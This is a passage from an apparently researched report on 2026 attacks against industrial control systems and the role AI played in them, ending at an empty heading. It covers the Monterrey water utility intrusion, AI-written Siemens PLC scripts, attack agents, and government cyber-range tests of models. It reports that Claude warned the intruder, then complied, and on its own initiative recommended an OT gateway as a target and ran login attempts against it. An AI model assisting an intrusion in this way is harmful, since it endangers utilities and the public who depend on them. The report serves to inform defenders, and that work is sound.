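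The Polish government blamed Russia, but investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska tied the servers used in the attack to a group that others associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

The attacker was more capable than the one at Risevatnet, and default accounts saved it a good deal of work. CERT Polska is one of the few official bodies to have seen signs of AI in an attack of this kind. It judged that a language model had probably written the core of the wiping program used against the manufacturing company. That program destroyed files on ordinary computers and did not affect any controllers.

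### American controllers, spring 2026

The United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. On 7 April the FBI, CISA and five other US government bodies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. The agencies at first named only one manufacturer, the American company Rockwell Automation. In a revised warning on 22 July they added Schneider Electric and Siemens and said other makes might be affected. They described the targeting as opportunistic and stressed that it revealed no new flaw in the products. The hackers got in through badly configured controllers exposed to the internet.

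Once inside, the intruders copied the controllers' programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and changed the figures that operators saw. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become unsafe without any warning. At one victim, they left the ordinary part of the program working and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. In the water tank example, the pump would start and stop as usual on most days, but the rule that should prevent an overflow would no longer apply.

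The FBI, CISA and others report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but they do not name victims or say how long any disruption lasted. They mention no injuries, and their technical account does not refer to AI.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, later investigated the group's preparations. According to IntelFusions' summary of its findings, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up and rotating a fleet of rented servers, some of which it had rented more than two years before the April warning. The servers carried ordinary commercial engineering software for several makes of controller, so the group needed no malicious software of its own and its traffic could pass for an engineer's routine work. Unit 42 identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers and says its targets were in both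 the United States and Britain.

The war therefore explains the timing of the attacks better than the timing of the preparations. These also differed from the preparations for Stuxnet or Triton. Eighteen months of work gave the attackers access to common brands of equipment wherever owners had left it exposed, and most of that work would still have been useful if any one utility had disconnected its controllers.

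### The water utilities, July 2026

On Monday 27 July the pump at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, was not working because attackers had shut down the controls of the well and the plant. Residents drew on the water tower while public works staff isolated the affected system, loaded a backup and restarted the plant. The mayor said this took about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that it took a couple of hours and that workers took manual control of the pump. Both accounts may be right, since a crew can run a pump by hand while it repairs the controller.

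Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota water systems that attackers targeted on 26 and 27 July. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, they knocked out several PLCs that report water levels, pressure and alarms over a cellular network. Water still reached every home, and the city restored communications by Tuesday afternoon, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept operating with manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026). In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed overnight and officials issued a brief boil-water advisory.

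The attackers' method was crude. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes intruders who changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which left the owners unable to monitor or control their equipment. The FBI had seen this on only two models of Rockwell controller. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several of its sites.

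Neither change required knowing what a controller did, so the effects varied. Locking a PLC that only reports a level stops staff from seeing that level, while locking one that runs a pump may leave a town without water pressure. The FBI and EPA list both flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. When pressure is lost, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, which is the usual reason for a boil-water notice. The harm to a utility also depended on whether its staff could run the system by hand.

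Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, called the targets "very low-hanging fruit". Their weakness was the internet connection, which the utility had often forgotten or never known about. Many of the controllers were attached directly to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that operators, suppliers and contractors had all installed such modems, sometimes without recording them, and that even utilities with mature security should check. Some owners had also kept default passwords.

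Contractors may also explain part of the scale. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by third parties, which would let an attacker repeat a successful attack on a contractor's other customers. That would fit the cluster in Minnesota, although the agencies did not name any state.

### How many utilities, and who did it

Published figures for the July attacks count different things. The FBI and EPA confirmed reports from utilities in at least seven states. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) cite unnamed sources for the figure of at least twelve states. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a tally that CSIS, a Washington research institute, compiled from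 public reports. The tally lists 51 attacks in five states: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama.

CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water-sector systems in July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). That count is higher than 51, but it is compatible with 51 attacks or with many more, because one utility can own several systems and not every attempt succeeds. It is safe to say that dozens of utilities were attacked. The figure of twelve states is probably right, but no named official has confirmed it.

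Harm to the public seems to have been slight. ABC News' sources knew of no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment, and Michigan's state police reported no known threat to public health there. But CISA's alert mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, which are a heavy burden for a utility with two or three operators.

Responsibility is less settled than most headlines suggested. Within days, US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. The FBI and EPA did not blame anyone in their alert. McLaughlin reported that the US government had still made no formal attribution by 12 August. President Trump had blamed the state of Minnesota without offering evidence.

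Accounts even conflict on whether anyone claimed the attacks. McLaughlin found that no well-known Iranian group, including CyberAv3ngers, had claimed them, while CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* states that CyberAv3ngers did. A claim would prove little, since such groups exaggerate.

The case for Iran rests on the choice of the same kind of target as in 2023 and the spring, the war in progress, and intelligence that officials have described but not published. Joe Slowik of the data company Dataminr, who re-examined the 2016 Kyiv attack, attributes the July attacks to the Guard's cyber command. The case is respectable, and stronger than the one at Oldsmar, because dozens of utilities found the same changes on their equipment. It establishes beyond reasonable doubt that an attack took place, but Iranian responsibility is only the most likely explanation.

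The evidence for a British case is weaker. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had shut down a power plant in the United Kingdom for four days at about the time of the American attacks, without affecting the national supply. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was responsible for both. He added that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. On 4 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that researchers considered the group behind the renewed targeting more capable than before.

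Neither the FBI and EPA alert nor CISA's alert of the same day mentions AI. In August, however, NSA, CISA and others reported AI-generated scripts in a warning about reconnaissance against Siemens controllers. Sabin connects that warning with the water attacks, but the FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell equipment, so the connection fits the wider spring campaign better than the events in Minnesota.

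### What the attackers needed to know

The attackers at Aliquippa, at Risevatnet and in Minnesota needed an exposed device with a weak password or none, and enough familiarity with the equipment to change a setting. CyberAv3ngers did this in 2023, and a pro-Russian group that uses Telegram to publicize its attacks apparently did it in 2025. None of these attacks required AI agents, so a rise in such attacks is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more capable, unless investigators find signs that the attackers used it.

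Attacks had probably been rare because groups lacked a motive, not the skill. The Unitronics attacks came weeks after the war in Gaza began, and the disruptions of 2026 started within about a month of the war with Iran. The number of exposed controllers is therefore a more useful measure, because it limits how many a newly motivated group can reach.

Attackers with modest skill have less control over the outcome. Whoever locked the American controllers could hardly have known which of them ran a pump. The Risevatnet intruder opened a valve above a river that could take forty times the extra flow. In most of these cases, someone with physical access to the site fixed the problem within hours. Only Lviv and the Irish water scheme were without service for about two days.

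The spring campaign is harder to call low-skilled. The attackers had to understand someone else's control program well enough to remove its safe limits and leave the rest running, and they had to learn the tools of at least three manufacturers. Mueller told Sabin that attackers used to need the devices themselves, or long study of the manuals, to target such equipment. If AI models are shortening that work, the first sign should be groups that can handle more makes of controller and better understand what they change, rather than more pumps with changed passwords.

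## What AI did in recorded intrusions

Public evidence about AI in attacks on control systems rests mainly on two cases from 2026. In January an intruder used commercial AI models inside the network of a Mexican water utility, but never reached the equipment that moves the water. Investigators later recovered the intruder's working files, which show in unusual detail what the models did. In August five US government bodies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts on Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in American plants, but they published very little that others could check.

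### The Monterrey water utility, January 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into several Mexican public bodies, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Mexico City's civil registry. The security firm Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and recovered a large collection of the intruder's material in late February. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists Monterrey's water utility among the victims. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company that had analysed the 2016 Kyiv software and Pipedream, to examine the intrusion at the utility.

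Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered items, most of them AI-written scripts. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude, which planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models, which sorted the collected data and produced structured summaries in Spanish.

An intruder who had already entered a water utility's office network told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the equipment from a web page. Nobody had asked Claude to look for control systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude classified the gateway as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Dragos reports that Claude recognized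 the gateway's value within hours of the intruder entering the office network.

Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. Both failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had accessed a control system or had seen how the plant was operating. A successful login might have let the intruder see or change the water levels, depending on how the utility had set up the gateway.

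The intruder remains unidentified. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks and noted only the intruder's consistent use of Spanish. Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was involved. The two firms also count the victims differently. Gambit found nine government agencies, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations and the water utility.

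### The model's share of the work

Claude's most obvious contribution was writing software quickly. It wrote one program of 17,000 lines and kept revising it as parts failed on the victims' networks. A second program went from a basic version to a finished one in two days. Dragos estimates that using Claude cut development time from days or weeks to hours. The techniques were old and publicly documented, and the analysts found nothing in them specific to industrial equipment.

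The model's second contribution was to recognize which server mattered. An office network can contain hundreds of servers, and an intruder who knows nothing about water treatment could easily overlook the important one. The Monterrey intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, and the model supplied it. Anyone who looked up the commercial gateway's name would probably have learned what it does, but with the model's help the intruder didn't have to think of looking it up.

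The intruder chose the victims, set the tasks and kept returning with new instructions. Hackread reports Gambit's figures for the whole campaign as 1,088 prompts and 5,317 resulting commands over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Claude ran around 75 per cent of the remote commands. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the model's reports told "the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next", according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. The model therefore gave much of the advice as well as doing the work, but a person decided whether to follow that advice.

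The intrusion is at the third degree on the scale of AI involvement, an agent acting under direction. The work on the gateway, rated separately, is also at the third degree but near its upper end. After a general instruction to survey the network, the model picked the target, researched it and tried to get in. But when the attempts failed, the attacker turned to other systems, and so was still in charge by the test of who decides what to do when something goes wrong.

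The share of commands that a model runs is a poor guide to how much it decided, because one instruction to abandon a gateway and steal tax records instead matters more than many commands that list files. VentureBeat compares Monterrey with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against 30 targets. That figure and Gambit's 75 per cent measure different things, and neither counts decisions.

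Dragos says that far more attackers understand office networks than control systems, and concludes from the model's recognition of control systems that a model that points them out will send some of the first group towards them. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, warning that AI expands the pool of people able to target OT.

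The argument is sound on skill but weaker on motive, because this intruder wanted data, and learning about the gateway did not make them want to cause disruption. The same assistance would matter more to attackers like those who targeted American water utilities in July, who wanted disruption and seem to have known little about the equipment they locked.

### The companies' replies, and Dragos's own interest

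Anthropic told reporters in February that it had investigated and disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It said its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included tools to disrupt such misuse. Claims Journal reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. In the same article, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's requests and that it had banned the accounts.

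OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with Dragos's finding that GPT models processed the stolen material. Both can be true if the models refused requests to attack something but accepted requests to sort and summarise data, which look like ordinary office work. Such refusals would have limited the models' role in the break-in, but the attacker could still have used the models to analyse the stolen data.

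Dragos, which sells software and services for monitoring OT networks, concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that owners need to see what happens inside their control networks. That may well be right, but Monterrey is an odd case to base it on, because the gateway's login kept the intruder out. Dragos also advertises its report as covering the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", which is stronger than its finding that the intruder did not get into that environment.

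Other parts of Dragos's analysis deserve more trust because they go against its commercial interest in alarming customers. Dragos wrote that public discussion had sometimes amplified fear of autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure, and that it was not seeing that level of capability among attackers of industrial systems. It also wrote that the models gave attackers no new OT-specific abilities. However, the assessment dates from the spring of 2026, before the attack agents of the autumn came into wide use.

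### The Siemens advisory of 19 August 2026

The second case comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), advisory AA26-231A from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It describes activity against five families of Siemens controllers, ranging from the S7-200, S7-300 and S7-400 of the 1990s to the current S7-1500, including its safety-controller versions. The agencies say attackers found controllers exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and used AI to write scripts for breaking into them. The scripts imitated ordinary monitoring software so that security staff would overlook them. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

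The agencies judge that the activity is probably long-term reconnaissance. They think the attackers are refining their tools against particular controller models and learning how each target works so that they can disrupt it later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

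The agencies list writing to the controllers' memory among the things the attackers were already doing, but they treat disruptive writing as something still to come. Both can be true if the attackers wrote harmless values as a test, which is one explanation the agencies offer. Even a harmless test would be serious for the owner of a water tank, because anyone who can write a harmless value to an unauthenticated PLC can usually write a harmful one.

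On the published evidence, this is a second-degree case, in which a model wrote programs and people presumably chose the controllers, ran the programs and judged the results. The agencies say AI let the attackers revise their code quickly and adapt to defences. This might mean an agent was doing the revising, but the agencies do not describe one operating on a victim's network.

### Whether the scripts reduced the skill required

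In the advisory's most quoted sentence, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA write that AI-generated scripts are "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against control systems. If that is right, future attackers may not need the long preparation that went into Stuxnet or Triton.

The agencies do not publish samples of the scripts, give the number of incidents or identify any victims. They also do not name the AI model, explain how they know that a model wrote the code, or attribute the activity to anyone. They may have good reasons, since the campaign was still under way and some of the information may come from intelligence that the NSA would not want to reveal. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that several of the agencies referred reporters' questions to the White House and the NSA, and neither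 replied. Siemens did not respond to requests for comment either.

The claim about time is plausible because the Monterrey files show the same thing in detail. The claim about expertise depends on whether the attackers already had the skills. According to Unit 42, CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months preparing with commercial engineering software for several makes of controller. If that group wrote the Siemens scripts, AI saved some time for people who could already do the work, but if newcomers wrote them, the agencies have found what Dragos was warning about. Outsiders cannot tell which it was because the scripts have not been attributed.

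The scripts relied on free, public code for communicating with Siemens controllers, written for legitimate purposes, and the older S7 protocol does not check who is sending. A competent programmer with no industrial background could therefore have produced something similar without AI, though more slowly and only if they knew such code existed. The consultancy 1898 & Co. points out that the advisory names no new vulnerability and concerns a change in the attackers' abilities, not a defect in a product. That change could be large for a person who cannot program, but it is probably smaller than "dramatically" implies for the groups most likely to attack American infrastructure.

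Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests the security of industrial networks, takes the stronger view. He told Greig that AI had helped people turn a published flaw into a working script faster, even if they could not have written the script themselves. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said. He described the Siemens activity as the first half of an operation whose second half takes little effort. That would be true if the attackers aimed to lock or erase whatever controllers they could reach, as in Minnesota. But the Triton attackers probably had a controller to study and years of access, and the second half of their operation still went wrong.

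Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, agrees that AI makes it much easier to write scripts for PLCs. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), he argues that the answer is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Both men run companies that would profit from their advice. Their views are compatible, because an AI-written script needs the same network connection as a hand-written one.

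### A water-plant attack program that would not have worked

A case from the same spring shows how relying on a model's output instead of knowledge of a plant can fail. On 16 April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, a program meant to find Israeli desalination and water treatment plants and change their chlorine levels. Political messages in the code supported Iran, the Palestinians and Yemen. News coverage treated the program as a threat to drinking water.

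Darktrace had noticed that its sample did not run properly because of a mistake in the code that chose targets by country. Dragos, which had examined the program in March, thought it had much worse problems. Dragos's *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to produce OT malware with a language model. The file locations and program names meant to identify a desalination plant did not exist, and the analysts concluded that a model had probably guessed them. The code for communicating with controllers was also unrealistic. According to Jimmy Wylie, the analyst who led Dragos's work on Pipedream, correcting the targeting would not have made the program dangerous.

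Wylie estimated that a working version would take "easily months of effort". The makers would have to study desalination and then the particular plant, and would probably have to break into it first to collect the information. *ZionSiphon*, published by Nozomi Networks, another industrial security firm, similarly describes the program as a mock-up or proof of concept that does not function, and mentions its makers' limited understanding of how plants work.

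ZionSiphon is good evidence that a model's confident guesses about a plant are useless when nobody checks them. It is weaker evidence about what models can do, because nobody has established which model the makers used or how well they used it, and models have improved a good deal since. The makers seem to have asked for finished code for plants that neither they nor the model had ever seen. At about the same time, the Monterrey intruder got far better results from an agent that could see a real network, try things and read the errors.

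Dragos regularly finds broken tools of this sort in public malware collections. It counts fewer than ten publicly known samples that can threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*. CyberScoop places the episode in a longer dispute about how much attention defenders should give AI when established groups are already inside American infrastructure. Wylie complained that a utility's few security staff would spend their time on ZionSiphon instead of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group with a record of real intrusions.

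### Attack agents in the autumn of 2026

Since the summer, attackers have had ready-made agents, the same tools security testers use to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. The agent searches for a way in, selects a known technique, checks whether it worked and plans the next step. Such tools are free to download, so an attacker no longer has to assemble a system out of chat sessions as the Monterrey intruder did.

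In February, according to Claims Journal, Amazon researchers reported that a few hackers had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre gave the first official confirmation that packaged agents had hit infrastructure operators in the country, in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. It said the attacks had affected at least two sectors and that every attack it knew of had compromised the victim's IT systems.

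Two days later the NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different figures to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he counted five cases, in four of which the attackers got in. Three of the targets were infrastructure operators, which in Switzerland include electricity, drinking water and telecoms providers, and the attackers got into two of them. Nobody has explained why his count of successful attacks was one lower than the notice implied. Schütz said there had been no major outages. The NCSC has not named the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

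The American warnings are broader and even less specific about victims. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in government, law enforcement and several infrastructure sectors. An executive order requires the agency to call AI "super intelligence", so the term does not refer to a more advanced kind of system (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). In the same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at infrastructure organisations.

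ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing one open-source agent within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October, but a search of archived web pages up to late November found 8,427 control panels for it, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, but removing the original did not stop people from copying it.

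According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise these attacks, so the attacks remain at the third degree, though they are closer to the fourth than Monterrey was. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an agent at work, and the NCSC says the agents switch to another known method when a defence stops them. The software is therefore handling many of the small failures that a person would have had to deal with in an earlier intrusion. How closely people supervise the attacks is not public, and it could range from close attention to an occasional glance at a screen.

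This makes Dragos's spring assessment out of date for office networks but not for control systems. The FBI describes attacks that run from reconnaissance to data theft, and the Swiss victims lost control of IT systems. Schütz also said that agents "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw, and the NCSC lists easily guessed passwords and known software vulnerabilities among the weaknesses they exploit. None of these agents is publicly known to have reached a PLC. But on a shared network like the one in Lviv, an agent that had taken over the servers would have a direct route to the controllers.

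### No physical effect traced to AI

As of early December 2026, no public source shows that an AI model did a significant part of the work in an intrusion with a confirmed physical effect, such as a stopped pump, a power cut or damaged equipment. The closest case is the Siemens activity, in which AI-written scripts reached working controllers but no disruption was reported.

| Case | Degree of AI involvement | Furthest point reached | Public evidence |
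|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | 3 | Login page of an industrial gateway | Analysis of more than 350 recovered items |
| ZionSiphon, spring 2026 | 2 | None; the program did not work | The program itself, examined by several firms |
| Siemens S7 controllers, August 2026 | 2 | Memory of PLCs in the United States | The agencies' description |
| Swiss operators, November 2026 | 3, possibly higher | IT systems | Official statements without named victims |
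| Campaigns reported by the FBI, from October 2026 | 3, possibly higher | IT systems and stolen data | Technical signs of the tools, without named victims |

The fact that no effect has been traced to AI offers limited reassurance, because victims' records rarely show whether a model was involved. If the intruders in the spring campaign against American PLCs had asked a chatbot to explain the control programs they altered, there would be no sign of it on the equipment. The evidence would be in the attackers' files or in the records of the company that ran the model.

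In Monterrey, Gambit found such files. If the attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record either, and investigators would have to seize the machines. Some physical effects of 2026 may therefore have involved AI without investigators knowing. This is least likely for the July lockouts and more likely for the spring reprogramming, which took far more understanding of the equipment.

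## What tests of AI models show

Researchers test how far an AI agent can get alone by giving a model a target and a goal, leaving it to work, and seeing where it stops. The target is usually a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack does no harm. The recorded intrusions cannot show how far an agent would get alone, because people directed them and investigators recovered only part of the evidence.

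Scores rose quickly in 2026, so the month of a test matters as much as its result. The tests also differ in how closely they resemble an industrial plant. The most striking result, from December, comes from a simulated office network with no industrial equipment.

### Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a control system

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, built a range called Cooling Tower that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and another called The Last Ones that simulates a company's office network. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the industrial attack has seven steps and the office attack has 32. In both, the model starts with access to the network and has to find its way from there. Step counts are a poor guide to difficulty, since a model finished the 32-step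 range a month before any model finished the seven-step one.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced and offered only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against reading this as weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the IT parts of the range.

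According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. AISI noted that a later version of a model can be noticeably more capable without any new release.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Luck may therefore explain part of the improvement since April, though the gain on the other range makes that less likely. An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

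Repeated attempts are riskier in a working plant, where staff may notice the failures. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On the scale of AI involvement, a completed run is at the fourth degree, since AISI set the goal and the model did the rest. But the network was small, and the result doesn't show whether a real safety system, or an operator who saw a strange reading, would have stopped the model.

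The May result is also old for this field. AISI's December tests used a different range, but the models were much stronger, so 3 in 10 is probably too low for the best models available now.

### How quickly the scores have risen

AISI tracks the trend with a larger set of short exercises, each of which tests a skill such as attacking a website. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, called the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's rules.

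In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the yearly increase from threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend as well. AISI cannot measure the margin precisely, because both models solved almost all of its longest exercises, and only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more. The exercises test general hacking skills, so they are a better guide to how well an agent would move through an office network than to what it would do once it reached a PLC.

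Scores also rise with the computing budget. In its study of seven models on the two ranges, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no sign of a ceiling. AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and thought a larger budget would have raised the scores. An attacker with enough time and money could therefore expect to get further than the models did in the tests.

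### Why skill with office networks matters for a plant

Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, where many attacks on plants begin. The intruders who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 started in the distribution companies' office networks, and the Triton attackers in Saudi Arabia also started in an office network. SecurityWeek reported that in Monterrey, Claude guided an intruder inside the water utility's ordinary network towards its industrial equipment.

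The machines between an intruder and a programmable logic controller (PLC) are mostly ordinary computers, since operator screens and engineering workstations usually run Windows. A PLC with an unauthenticated protocol adds no further obstacle, so most of the work of reaching it is breaking into those computers, though doing so does not reveal what the controller is for.

An attacker doesn't need to cross an office network to reach a controller on the public internet, like those in Minnesota. The ability to cross one matters most for owners who have taken their controllers off the internet but left a path to them from the office. Their safety depends on intruders failing to cross the office network, and tests on simulated office networks measure how likely an AI agent is to fail.

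### Zero Energy, a hardened office network

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design.

AISI's earlier cyber ranges contained a weak path that the designers had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its separate corporate, management and research networks, dedicated workstation for sensitive administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the computers. AISI told the models to take administrative control of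 the research network and gave them no login details.

| Model (all from OpenAI) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs instead of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

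The models' methods are more informative than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The attack agents that criminals used in the autumn mostly try known techniques against known weaknesses, so an owner who had fixed those weaknesses could expect to stop the agents. Zero Energy's designers had fixed most of the known weaknesses, but two models still got through.

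AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second definition more closely, since it is a simulation and AISI set a single narrow goal.

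### Where Zero Energy was easier than a real target

A mistake AISI made in the range's router let the models pass for machines inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The successes therefore do not show that either model could have got in from outside. For a plant owner who relies on a barrier between the office and the controllers, this is the most important gap, because the test did not measure whether the models could cross a barrier.

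The mistake does not fully explain the Astra models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time, and the Astra models still had to defeat the internal defences. Real networks have such mistakes too. Specialists spent five months securing the range and a national agency reviewed its design, so if it still contained a serious mistake, a small water utility's network may well contain several.

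AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation. The computers lacked the security patches issued from September 2026 onwards. Up-to-date systems with those protections would have been harder to attack, but AISI has no figure for how much harder.

The network also had no security staff or defending AI to respond to what its automatic protective software detected. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate set of tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gives some reason to think this matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent against 85 on finding and exploiting software flaws. But their scores on evading detection were almost the same, at 52 and 51 per cent.

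Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict its 11 successes on Zero Energy. "Hardened" probably means different things in the two evaluations. Zero Energy had good architecture but also missing patches, disabled protections and a faulty router.

Zero Energy was also small, with no real users and no old systems left over from earlier projects. It ran on the company's own premises without cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. This matters less for industrial sites, where control networks often run on the premises. The lack of old equipment probably made the range harder to attack than a typical plant, where a workstation may run software that its maker stopped updating years ago.

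AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from the models. But the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks that human guidance, better supporting software or a bigger budget could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

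### The British response

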